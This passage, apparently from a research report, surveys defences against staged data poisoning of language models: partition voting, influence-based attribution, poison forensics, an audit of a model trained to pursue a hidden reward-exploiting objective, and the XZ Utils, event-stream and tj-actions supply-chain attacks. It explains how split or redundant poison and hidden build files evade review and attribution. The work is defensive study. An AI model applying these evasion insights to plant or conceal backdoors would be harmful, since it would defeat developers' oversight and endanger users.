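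The guarantee also requires trustworthy timestamps. Wang and Feizi assume that attackers can choose when to post their documents but cannot directly set the dates. This assumption is reasonable for a news site that dates its own headlines. On the open web, the owner of a page can write any date on it, and backdated pages could put poison into months when no attack was under way. Wang and Feizi suggest, as one alternative, using the date on which the developer first saw each document, which depends on the developer's own records. Even with correct dates, the limit on duration still applies. With one model for each of the 29 months of Anthropic's crawl for Claude Opus 5, the vote could withstand an attack of at most 14 months, and only if all the models agreed.

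### Why language models are harder to protect

A classifier picks from a short list of answers, so counting votes is simple. A language model writes one token at a time, and changing an early token changes the text that every later vote depends on. An answer can also have many acceptable wordings, so a changed word isn't necessarily harmful.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) handles this by separating two guarantees. Stability means that the poison cannot change any token, and validity means that it cannot produce a specified harmful output. The largest experiment tested models that call software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 partitions and trained a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5%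 of the data, to produce a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because the 500 models ran one after another on a single processor. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

Guarantees for ordinary text were much weaker. With preference data in 20 partitions, the basic method could guarantee that one poisoned example would leave about the first six tokens of a reply unchanged. With nine poisoned examples, the average guarantee fell to half a token or less. Voting worked better in practice than the guarantee suggests. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published attack, the highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting reduced it to 5.7%. They say triggered backdoors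 remain an open problem.

For staged poisoning, the main weakness is that all these models start from the same pretrained model. The guarantee covers only the data the developer partitioned, so poison in the pretraining data can affect every vote. The monthly headline classifiers of Wang and Feizi have the same weakness because they share one pretrained text model.

To close this gap, a developer would have to keep the partitions separate from pretraining onwards and train a complete model on each. Dividing Souly and colleagues' largest corpus among 50 models would give each about 5.2 billion tokens, less than the smallest training set in their experiments. Each model would see about five of the 250 poisoned documents, probably too few to create the backdoor. But the formal guarantee could cover at most 25 poisoned documents, and the developer would have 50 weak models instead of one strong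 one. For now, voting is most practical for narrow fine-tuning tasks with short answers, such as choosing a tool, when the developer already trusts the pretrained model.

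## Can a harmful behaviour be traced back to parts that act together?

Filters and voting schemes have to work before anyone has seen the backdoor operate. Once a model has misbehaved, an auditor has the harmful output and the prompt that produced it. The prompt contains the trigger, so the obvious first step is to search every dataset for the prompt's phrases. For the German backdoor of Clarke and colleagues, a search for the user name would find all 5,000 poisoned number lists. If the search finds no matches, or far too many, the auditor can use data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to the output.

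### How attribution scores an example

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, in which the auditor removes one example, trains the model again and measures how the behaviour changes. Let f be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the harmful answer, and let θ be the weights of the trained model. The leave-one-out influence of an example z is

f(θ trained without z) − f(θ).

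A large negative value means that the harmful answer becomes much less likely once z is gone. Nobody can afford to retrain a language model once for every document in its corpus, so in practice auditors estimate this number. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017, do this without any retraining:

influence of z ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

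Here N is the number of training examples and ℓ(z, θ) is the model's loss on z, which measures how badly the model predicts z. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the direction in which the weights would start to move if z were removed from the training data. H describes how the average training loss curves around the current weights, so multiplying by its inverse estimates how far the weights would move given the remaining data. The gradient ∇f(θ) then converts that movement into a change in the behaviour. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so all practical versions approximate it.

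The usual way to score a group of examples is to add up its members' scores. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that this additivity comes from the approximation, not from training itself. The effect of retraining without the group can be much larger or smaller than the sum.

### Two parts that need each other

In an idealised case of staged poisoning, an auditor has clean data and two suspicious parts, A and B, and can retrain the model on any combination of them. The attack success rate is 0% with clean data alone, 0% when only A or only B is added, and 100% when both are added.

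Adding either part alone to clean data doesn't change the rate, so both parts look harmless. Removing either part alone from the full data lowers the rate by 100 points, so each part looks fully responsible. The two removal effects sum to 200 points, although the whole attack raises the rate by only 100.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages the change a part makes over every order in which the parts could be added. If A comes first, A adds 0 points and B adds 100. If B comes first, the numbers are reversed, so each part gets an average of 50.

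Now suppose A and B are redundant, so either one alone produces the full 100%. The table gives the results for part A in both situations, and those for B are identical. The last row is the combined effect I, which is the success rate with both parts minus the rates with each part alone.

| Measurement, in percentage points | A and B both needed | A or B enough |
|---|---|---|
| Change when A joins the clean data | 0 | +100 |
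| Change when A leaves the full data | −100 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 50 | 50 |
| Combined effect I | +100 | −100 |

An auditor who suspects that the parts of an attack work only in combination should therefore remove parts from the full data one at a time. Training on each part separately would make both look harmless, as it would have in the PPO experiments of Sanderson and colleagues. But redundant parts look harmless when removed one at a time, and the auditor rarely knows in advance which situation applies, so it is safer to run both tests. For ten parts, that takes 22 training runs, including one on the clean data and one on everything. An exact Shapley calculation needs all 1,024 combinations and gives the same answer in both columns. It can help divide responsibility among suppliers, but a developer can't use it to determine whether removing one supplier's data would stop the behaviour.

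The auditor must also decide what counts as a part. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to create a backdoor. Removing one would probably leave enough for the backdoor to work, so leave-one-out retraining would give every document a score near zero. The auditor therefore has to remove all copies of a part together, which requires grouping documents by similarity or source before testing.

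### Methods that drop the additive assumption

Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, made an early attempt to model how examples interact. They distinguish examples that repeat each other's information from cases where a model can learn something only from several examples together, and they observe that existing methods handle neither properly. Their alternative is to simulate the training run. If L is the model's loss on the test example of interest, each training step changes it according to

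new L = α × old L + β,

where α and β depend on the examples used in that step. Suppose two examples each halve the loss. Starting from 100, whichever comes first lowers it by 50 and whichever comes second lowers it by only 25. An additive score cannot represent this.

Guu and colleagues recorded real fine-tuning runs of language models, including T0 with 3 billion parameters, to learn the α and β of each example. In the smaller experiments, each run used 64 examples from a pool of 100. They fitted the simulator on 20 runs and tested it on 10 others. With a lightweight fine-tuning method, the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses was about 0.89 on two language tasks, compared with 0.45 and 0.04 for TracIn-CP, an additive method based on gradients. When training updated all the weights, the simulator's correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

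However, this simulator cannot represent the two-part attack. It tracks only the loss, so it cannot record that A has altered the model without yet altering its behaviour. If neither A nor B alone changes the loss from its starting value, the simulator predicts that A followed by B will not change it either. The simulator also needs many recorded runs. Guu and colleagues used 20 to 60 training steps per example and acknowledge that pretraining is an exception to their assumption that extra runs are feasible, because a single run can take months.

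The estimator of Heo and colleagues, from May 2026, needs no repeated runs. It keeps the influence function and adds a term for every pair of examples. Write u_z = H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ) for the drift that example z accounts for. The estimated effect of removing a group S is then

(1/N) · Σ ∇f(θ)ᵀ u_z + (1/2N²) · ΣΣ u_aᵀ H_f u_b,

where the first sum covers the members of S, the double sum covers all pairs a and b in S, and H_f describes how the behaviour measure f curves as the weights change. If f is a loss, a positive pair term generally means that the two examples do overlapping work, and a negative one means that they complement each other. For classifiers, they show that similar examples with the same label tend to overlap, whereas similar examples with different labels tend to complement each other, because together they mark out the boundary between two classes.

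They tested the estimator against real retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression up to ResNet-9, a small image classifier. In most cases they removed groups of 400 similar examples, retrained the model, and compared the actual ranking of the groups' effects with the predicted one. Adding the pair term raised the rank correlation in every combination, by up to 0.67.

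In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the estimator was used to choose useful training data for seven tasks, picking 13,534 examples for each from a pool of about 270,000. Models fine-tuned on these examples scored 66.9 on average, compared with 63.0 for random choices and 57.3 for additive influence functions. The additive method did worse than random choice largely because it kept picking near-duplicates. Accounting for pairs added very little computation. Both methods took about 31 GPU-hours, nearly all of it for preparing the model and computing gradients, while the selection step took 0.07 GPU-hours.

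These results are good evidence that attribution can correct for redundancy at the scale of a real language model. They are much weaker evidence about parts that depend on each other, because the retraining tests deliberately used groups of similar examples. The estimator's design also limits its use against staged attacks, because it adds up the drifts u_z and accounts for interactions only in how the combined drift affects f. If part A changes what the model learns from part B, the drifts don't add up. An earlier method by Basu and colleagues was designed to model this effect, but it was unstable in these experiments.

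The other limit is that the estimator considers only pairs. Suppose an attack needs all three of its parts, so removing one, two or all three lowers the success rate from 100% to 0%. The three single effects sum to 300 points. Removing any pair lowers the rate by 100 points, not 200, so each of the three pairs needs a correction of 100. Subtracting those corrections leaves 0, so a method that considers only pairs would wrongly estimate that removing all three parts has no effect.

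*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores whole subsets of the training data directly. A subset's score is how much more uncertain the model's output on a given prompt becomes when the subset is missing from the training data, calculated with a probabilistic approximation of the model. In controlled backdoor attacks, the method retrieved the poisoned examples. But searching every subset is infeasible, so the paper switches to a simpler score with diminishing returns, meaning that an example never adds more to a large set than to a smaller one. This property guarantees that picking examples one by one reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. It also means the score cannot represent complementary parts, where part B adds nothing by itself but a great deal once part A is present.

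### Tracing poison to its source

Security researchers have built tools for tracing poison that start from a single misclassified input. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes poisoning as a group effect, in which an attack needs a critical mass of examples and each one contributes little. Ordinary influence functions did badly in the paper's tests. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 69% of the examples these functions identified were poisoned, and they found fewer than 69% of the poisoned examples. On the much larger ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

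Their own method starts by treating all the training data as possible poison and gradually rules out the clean examples. It splits the data into two clusters according to how each example affects the model's last layer. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one cluster and tests the copy on the misclassified input. If the copy makes the same mistake with at least as much confidence, the method rules out that cluster and splits the remaining data again. When it can rule out nothing more, it counts whatever is left as poison.

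Shan and colleagues tried this on six attacks against image and malware classifiers, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each setup. At least 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours. In one attack, the poison it missed had relatively little effect. Removing it lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, whereas removing the same number of poisoned examples at random lowered it by 1.02%.

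In those six attacks, the poisoned examples all have much the same effect, so the attack needs enough of them but doesn't need different kinds. If A and B were complementary and fell into different clusters, each with a lot of clean data, forgetting either cluster would stop the misclassification. The method could then clear neither cluster, and it would stop with far too many suspected examples. If A and B were redundant, forgetting A would change nothing while B remained, so the method might clear A, and later B for the same reason.

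In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) prove that a version of the redundancy problem occurs when a model is flexible enough to fit the clean data and the poison equally well at the same time. The best-fitting models are then the same for any mixture that contains some of each. If two suppliers have contributed the same poison, removing either supplier's data and retraining perfectly still gives a poisoned model, so neither supplier looks responsible. In practice, removing enough copies does make a difference, since 100 poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to work in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

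UTrace therefore removes nothing. At up to 50 saved points in the training run, it compares the gradient of each training example with the gradient of the misclassified input:

score = Σ η · cos(gradient of the training example, gradient of the misclassified input),

where η is the learning rate at each saved point and the cosine measures how closely the two directions agree. Each supplier's score is the average of its highest-scoring examples, usually the top 32. Copies held by other suppliers make no direct difference to this comparison.

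Rose and colleagues tested it with ten suppliers. One to four of them were malicious, and the poison was divided among those. The table compares it with a method that makes the model approximately forget one supplier at a time. Each figure is the share of malicious suppliers identified, with thresholds set so that about 0.1% of innocent suppliers would be falsely accused.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Forgetting, 1 malicious supplier | Forgetting, 4 | UTrace, 1 | UTrace, 4 |
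|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger with wrong labels (BadNets) | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Wrong labels for one group of similar images | 92.1% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Subtly altered images aimed at one test image (Witches' Brew) | 25.0% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Subtly altered images that plant a backdoor (Sleeper Agent) | 79.4% | 9.4% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In the first row, the forgetting method wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of innocent suppliers, more than intended. For the other attacks, splitting the poison among four suppliers sharply reduced detection by both methods. The rankings were more reliable than the flags. In the Witches' Brew tests, the supplier that UTrace ranked highest was always malicious, even when four suppliers shared the poison. A developer could reasonably use such a ranking to decide whom to investigate first, but not as proof.

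These tests divide one kind of poison among several suppliers, so they are closer to the redundant case than to parts that need each other. It is uncertain how UTrace would handle parts that need each other. It makes its comparisons during a run that includes all the poison, so if A arrives first and prepares the model, B's push towards the harmful answer could show up at a later saved point, but A itself might never push in that direction. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that the poison aligns with the harmful output, and that poison might instead act indirectly by changing a network's internal features.

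Separate training stages make tracing harder still. The influence formula assumes one training run on one pool of data. In a pipeline with a reward model, the preference data never train the language model directly, so an auditor would have to trace the behaviour to the reward model, and then the reward model's scores to the preference data.

If the parts are complementary, finding and removing only some of them can still stop the attack. The developer should also look for the rest, since a later delivery could replace what was removed. If the parts are redundant, an incomplete trace doesn't stop the behaviour. *Potion* (2024), a method for removing poison from a trained model, cites research showing that retraining fails when some poison is unidentified, because that poison restores the backdoor. *Potion* instead edits the model using the poison the auditor has found. In tests on image classifiers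 with up to 2% poison, its repairs lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

### When nobody has seen the behaviour

A dormant backdoor gives these methods nothing to trace, because they all start from a known behaviour or a misclassified input. The same is true in federated learning. For example, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) searches for malicious participants only after someone has identified a misclassified input. An auditor could still choose a feared output, such as leaked credentials, and check which training examples make it more likely on ordinary prompts. But a well-made backdoor barely changes the model's answers to them, so there may be little effect to attribute to any example.

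Access to the training data can still help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The researchers first taught the model about systematic errors in reward models, largely through invented documents describing them, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The finished model also exploited errors that the second step had not covered, so its behaviour drew on both steps.

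Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it didn't find the objective. The successful teams used several techniques, including behavioural tests, analysis of the model's internal activity and searches of the training data. Because they had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the data alone contributed. Four teams are also a small sample.

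The task was also easier than finding a staged backdoor in two ways. The documents described the reward-model errors in plain language, so a team that searched for the right subject could read about them. The model also behaved oddly in ordinary conversations, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, so the teams had a behaviour to investigate without needing a trigger.

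## How did multi-stage open-source attacks pass review piece by piece?

In the poisoning experiments, researchers play both the attacker and the defender. Attacks on open-source software show how real reviewers behave when they aren't told to expect one. Investigators have reconstructed three such attacks in detail. In two of them, the attacker first made harmless contributions that maintainers accepted. The harmful code mostly got through because nobody read it.

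An open-source project keeps its source code in a public repository. Contributors propose changes, and a maintainer reviews them and adds them to the repository as commits, each recording one set of changes. A maintainer periodically packages the source files into a release archive. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora usually build the software from that archive, which can contain files that aren't in the repository.

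### XZ Utils: the target and the parts

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many basic parts of Linux depend on. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. The attack targeted the OpenSSH server, which people use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ Utils itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to work with systemd, the program that starts services. Systemd's library loaded liblzma, the XZ compression library. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on a server without logging in.

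Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described how the parts fit together. Binary test files contained the hidden code, and an altered build file extracted it and put it into liblzma. The code used indirect functions, a legitimate feature that lets a library choose between several versions of a function when a program starts. This let the backdoor run early and redirect part of OpenSSH's login check.

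The parts of the attack depended on each other. Collin wrote on the website of his project, Tukaani (2024), that the test files were harmless without the trigger code, which never entered the repository. The hidden script also stopped if indirect functions were unavailable.

### Two years of ordinary work

The main attacker used the name Jia Tan. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates Jia Tan's first patch, which added a settings file for text editors, to 29 October 2021. A second patch, a month later, fixed an apparent build problem. The first patch Collin merged, in February 2022, added missing safety checks. Collin saw small, useful changes. Only Jia Tan's name connects these early patches to the backdoor, and Cox considers them harmless even in hindsight.

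Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, analysed 1,020 commits and found that Jia Tan worked more on documentation and translations than on source code. Such work builds a reputation without attracting much scrutiny. Only eight commits contained malicious code, all from 2024. Przymus and Durieux conclude that this pattern is hard to distinguish from the work of an enthusiastic, honest volunteer. Collin later reviewed the commits himself and marked most of them "OK" in his notes for Tukaani. The faults he lists are mainly ordinary, such as a memory leak and some typos.

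The next step took place on the project's mailing list and involved no code. Between April and June 2022, two people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained there about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. On 29 June he wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

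Impatient users are common, so the complaints looked ordinary. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake, because many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. Kaspersky's Securelist article *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* adds that Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan all made similar spelling and grammar mistakes. Someone who reviewed only the code would have seen neither clue.

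By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could commit directly to the repository. A co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Jia Tan gained release rights in 2023. Cox credits Jia Tan with building version 5.4.2 that March, but Collin says he made that archive himself. Jia Tan then made and signed the archives for five other versions. Collin later checked those archives and found no malicious content.

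The archive for version 5.4.5 had incorrect file-ownership data. Collin noticed this before the official release, compared the archive with one he had made himself, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for version 5.6.0 would have revealed the altered build file.

### A faster function and a change to automated testing

In June 2023, an account named Hans Jansen contributed patches that used indirect functions to speed up a checksum calculation. Collin reworked the final commit, and Jia Tan merged it. Reviewers could see a small performance gain from a standard feature. The patches now look suspicious because the backdoor depended on them and Hans Jansen returned nine months later to press Debian to adopt the backdoored version, but Przymus and Durieux say it remains unclear whether the patches were part of the plan.

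The new feature interfered with automated testing by OSS-Fuzz, a Google fuzzing service that feeds unusual input to important open-source programs to find errors. Jia Tan had become the project's main contact for OSS-Fuzz in March 2023, with Collin's approval. On 7 July, Jia Tan asked Google to turn off indirect functions in the tested builds because they were incompatible with an error-checking tool.

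Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) accept in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that there was a compatibility problem. They explain that a bot labelled Jia Tan's OSS-Fuzz request "ready to merge" because it came from a listed contact with a history of contributions to the project. Approval quickly followed. A Google engineer later explained that each project decides which of its parts OSS-Fuzz tests. The request therefore succeeded largely because of the trust Jia Tan had earned in XZ Utils.

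Lins and colleagues believe that the change helped the attacker avoid detection, and *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) also describes it as reducing outside visibility. Both may overstate its importance. Freund found that the backdoor installed itself only during builds of Debian or RPM packages, so an ordinary fuzzing build probably wouldn't have contained it, although fuzzing might have drawn more attention to the feature that the backdoor used.

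### The test files and the release archive

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added several test files of compressed data, two of which contained the backdoor in compressed and disguised form. At least one of the files was deliberately damaged. Compression software needs such files to check that it handles bad input correctly. A note in the project, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that developers had made many of the test files by hand and that the files themselves were the best source available. A reviewer could see file names, a description and unreadable bytes. As Cox points out in *The xz attack shell script* (2024), the same code would have looked suspicious as an ordinary program file.

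Freund and Collin differ on whether the project used these files. Freund says no test in version 5.6.0 used them, which a careful reviewer might have found odd. Collin says the project's test script automatically picks up files in that folder and tries to decompress them. If he is right, checking for unused files would not have exposed the backdoor.

Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 the next day. The altered build file was in the release archive but not in the repository. Such a difference was normal, because standard tools generate several build files when someone packages a release. Jia Tan had also set the repository to ignore this file. Lins and colleagues describe this as a way to keep the malicious version out of the repository, but Collin considers the setting correct in itself, because the tools generate the genuine file.

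No one who read only the repository could have found the alteration. Someone who compared the file with its standard version would have seen a higher version number, a newer copyright year and a few obscure changes. Cox calls these "a fairly plausible set of diffs". GitHub, which hosted the repository, generated archives from the repository's contents, and those did not include the file. Jia Tan had uploaded the malicious archives by hand, with genuine signatures.

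A few days later, another harmful change got through even though it was readable. A single stray character made one of the build systems conclude that Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do, was unavailable. The repository lists Collin as the committer, and he found no signs of forged entries, so he apparently missed the error. The purpose of the change is unclear, since the OpenSSH backdoor didn't need it.

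### Version 5.6.1 and the pressure to adopt it

On 4 March, the backdoor began to cause errors in liblzma that users of Red Hat's distributions saw in Valgrind, a tool that detects faulty use of memory. Jia Tan first committed a misleading fix, then fixed the actual problem on 9 March by replacing the two test files, and released version 5.6.1. Jia Tan wrote in the commit message that the original files came from random data on Jia Tan's own machine, and that a fixed seed would make the new ones easier to reproduce. This was perhaps a reviewer's best chance to discover the backdoor, because a natural response was to ask for the program that generated the files.

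The attacker may also have been short of time. On 5 March, systemd's developers merged a change that stopped their library from loading liblzma. This change would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

Meanwhile, Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get the new version into Fedora 40. On 25 March, Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1, and other accounts with similar-looking addresses supported the request. One Debian contributor objected to someone other than the package's usual maintainer making such a large update, but did not object to the code. Debian updated two days after the request.

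### How Freund discovered the backdoor

Over several weeks, Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on machines running Debian's development version were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind was reporting errors. He was not reviewing XZ Utils at the time. When he timed a failed login, it took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. The delay came from the backdoor searching the program's memory for functions to replace.

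He first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the problem to the original project. He told Debian privately on 28 March 2024 and disclosed the attack publicly on 29 March, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0. By then, the backdoored releases had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions. Przymus and Durieux know of no use of the backdoor, and they attribute its discovery partly to luck. The backdoor was designed to resist investigation, for example by staying inactive in some debugging environments. If it had searched faster and caused no Valgrind errors, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

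It is still unclear whether all these steps belonged to one plan. Securelist suggests three possibilities: a small team worked on the attack for years, one person ran several identities, or a team manipulated an honest maintainer in early 2024. The malicious commits came at unusual times of day for Jia Tan, so someone else may have been using the account. But if Jia Tan was honest until 2024, the 2022 complaints from Kumar and Ens were probably a coincidence, which is hard to believe. In that case, the early contributions were not part of the attack either, and even a perfect review would have found nothing wrong with them.

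### event-stream: a new dependency

The 2018 attack on event-stream, a widely used JavaScript package on the public registry npm, also began with a helpful newcomer. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, right9ctrl made several useful changes, gained the original author's trust and took over the package.

On 9 September 2018, the new maintainer released a version of event-stream that depended on a little-known package called flatmap-stream, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018). Someone reading the change would have seen only a new dependency, which is common in JavaScript projects. The security company Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream* notes that flatmap-stream also appeared to do its stated job. Its files on GitHub looked harmless, but version 0.1.1 on npm was malicious, with part of the code encrypted in a file disguised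 as test data.

Adding a dependency can also let an attacker deliver the harmful part later. If a project accepts newer versions of a dependency automatically, the dependency's owner can publish a version with different code, and users will install it without any further change to the project they trust.

The malicious code targeted one application, a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. It used the description of the project it was running in as a decryption key, so it could be decrypted only inside Copay. The description worked much like a trigger. When Copay's developers built a release, the malicious code inserted code that stole account data and private keys from customers with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) mentions 8 million downloads, and the hidden code did nothing for nearly all of those users.

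The attack was discovered through a side effect, a strange warning from another programming tool, nodemon. A developer looked into the warning in October, and the investigation eventually led to flatmap-stream. On 20 November, a user named Ayrton Sparling reported the suspicious dependency. By then, that part of the attack had gone unexamined since its release 72 days earlier, and Copay had already shipped versions containing the malicious code.

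### tj-actions: one compromised project opens the next

Stolen credentials linked the stages of the tj-actions attack in March 2025, and human review played almost no part. The GitHub Actions service runs jobs such as tests automatically, and projects often build these jobs from shared components. More than 23,000 repositories used a component called tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files a change affects.

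*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (Gil, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) traces the attack back through two other projects: reviewdog, which helps automate code review, and SpotBugs, which finds errors in Java programs. At each step, the attacker used or stole a token, a credential that lets a program act on a user's behalf.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | What people could see |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | A proposed change to a SpotBugs repository caused an automated job to leak a maintainer's token | A proposal from an outside account |
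| 11 March 2025, 10:50 | The attacker used that token to add a new account to the main SpotBugs repository | An invitation from a real maintainer |
| 11 March, 10:52 | The new account created a branch (a separate line of changes) and deleted it within a second, but its automated job leaked the token of someone who also maintained reviewdog | An entry in the activity log |
| 11 March, 18:42 | The attacker pointed a reviewdog version label to malicious code, then restored it 110 minutes later | No suspicious commit in the project's main history |
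| Between then and 14 March | An automated job in changed-files ran the malicious reviewdog component and leaked a token that could modify changed-files | A routine job |
| 14 March, 15:10 | A project of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase ran a version of changed-files aimed at it | A routine job |
| 14 March, 16:57 | The attacker pointed every version label of changed-files to code that printed users' credentials in their job logs | Unusual output in the logs |

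A version label normally identifies a fixed release, but its owner can move it. Reviewers would have found little in reviewdog's main history, because the attacker had put the malicious commits in a fork, a separate copy of the repository. GitHub also doesn't record changes to version labels in its audit logs for free accounts.

One malicious commit entered changed-files through the project's usual process for accepting changes. The attacker disguised it as the work of a bot that updates dependencies, then added it to a genuine proposal from that bot. The project merged such proposals automatically, so no one had to read the code.

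An outside researcher warned Coinbase, which removed the affected job at 16:37, before the attacker expanded the attack to all users. The security company StepSecurity detected suspicious activity by the component the same day, 98 days after the first token theft. Gil and colleagues cannot explain why the attacker ended months of careful work by printing credentials in logs, where people were likely to notice them.

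### Why the stages passed

The table sorts the main stages by why they got through.

| Reason | XZ Utils | event-stream | tj-actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless in content | Early patches, support for indirect functions, the OSS-Fuzz request | Early contributions | None of the main stages |
| Suspicious, but nobody examined it properly | Binary test files and their replacements | The new dependency on a little-known package | The proposed change to SpotBugs and the disguised commit |
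| Outside the material under review | The altered build file in the release archive | Malicious code in the npm package but not on GitHub | Moved version labels, commits in forks and the branch that lasted one second |

Reading the harmless contributions more carefully would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with them. Reviewers could have questioned the unreadable test files or the unfamiliar dependency, but only by treating common practices as suspicious. To catch the altered build file, they first had to realise that the code users would receive was different from the code in the repository. The Landlock change was unlike the others because it was harmful, readable and part of the material that Collin handled, but he missed it.

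These cases are therefore weaker evidence about staged poisoning than they seem. They show that attackers can exploit gaps in what reviewers examine, but not that a reviewer can understand every part of an attack and still find nothing harmful. In all three, someone who decoded the right file could have found explicit malicious instructions, whereas the number lists of Clarke and colleagues contain none.

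Review before acceptance didn't expose any of the three attacks. Reading the code helped only after a slow login, a strange warning or suspicious activity had shown people where to look. In a separate test of review, University of Minnesota researchers submitted deliberately faulty patches to the Linux kernel for a 2021 study that they later withdrew. The kernel community banned the university and re-examined its contributions. It found that none of the buggy code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

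A poisoned model may give defenders fewer accidental clues than the XZ backdoor, which had to run extra code that slowed down logins. A backdoor learned from training data is part of the model's weights and doesn't change the amount of computation the model does for each token.

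## Which provenance checks would have caught those attacks?

In all three attacks, users received harmful code that reviewers of the main repository could not see. Provenance checks address that gap by comparing the published file with its stated source or by establishing who published it.

Whether a provenance check would have caught these attacks depends on where the attackers put the code. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a paper on catching backdoors in open-source projects, distinguishes malicious commits to a repository from code that attackers add only to the released package. In 2010 and 2011, attackers broke into the servers that distributed vsFTPd and ProFTPD, two file-transfer programs, and put backdoors in the releases. Comparing those releases with the repository would have exposed the change. In 2021, attackers committed a backdoor to the repository of the programming language PHP,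 so the same comparison would find no difference. The XZ Utils attackers used both methods, hiding code in the repository's test files and putting an altered build file only in the release archive.

### Comparing the archive with the repository

The auditor unpacks the release archive, fetches the repository as it stood at that release, and lists every file that differs. For XZ Utils 5.6.0, the list would have included the altered build file, but also many harmless generated files, included so that users don't need to install the tools that make them. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Kekäläinen, 2025) lists the differences for version 5.8.1, released a year after the attack. That archive has dozens of files missing from the repository, including a 26,434-line configuration script and a genuine, 274-line version of the file that Jia Tan altered.

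Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, rejects plain comparison for this reason in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025). *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* adds that checking all these differences by hand takes time that people could spend auditing the source code.

Kekäläinen, a Debian developer, concludes that a diligent packager could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor. Comparing the build file with copies in other Debian packages would have exposed it, but he considers that far too much work. That is true for a person, but a program could easily make the comparison because many projects share the same few genuine versions of such files. An auditor could also delete the generated files, regenerate them and compare the results, although different tool versions would cause some harmless differences.

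Comparing the npm package with its GitHub source would also have exposed flatmap-stream, the malicious dependency in the event-stream attack, because the package contained code that was missing from GitHub. This check would not have helped with tj-actions, because users ran files directly from GitHub and there was no separate archive to compare.

### Building from the repository

A distribution can avoid the comparison by ignoring the maintainer's archive and compiling the program from a snapshot of the repository, with build files it generates itself. The altered XZ build file would have been absent, so nothing would have extracted the hidden code from the test files. A copy of flatmap-stream built from its GitHub files would also have been harmless, and in neither case would anyone have had to notice anything suspicious.

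Few packages worked this way in 2024. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on and found that only 10 used the archive the hosting platform generates from the repository. They could not determine the source of 9 others.

NixOS developers generally prefer repository snapshots, but they could not use one for XZ Utils. Malka explains that the distribution needs XZ early in its build to unpack the source code of other programs, including Autoconf, which generates XZ's build files. The maintainer's archive already contains those files, so using it avoids the circular dependency. NixOS therefore distributed the malicious version, although the backdoor stayed inactive because it targeted Debian and Fedora.

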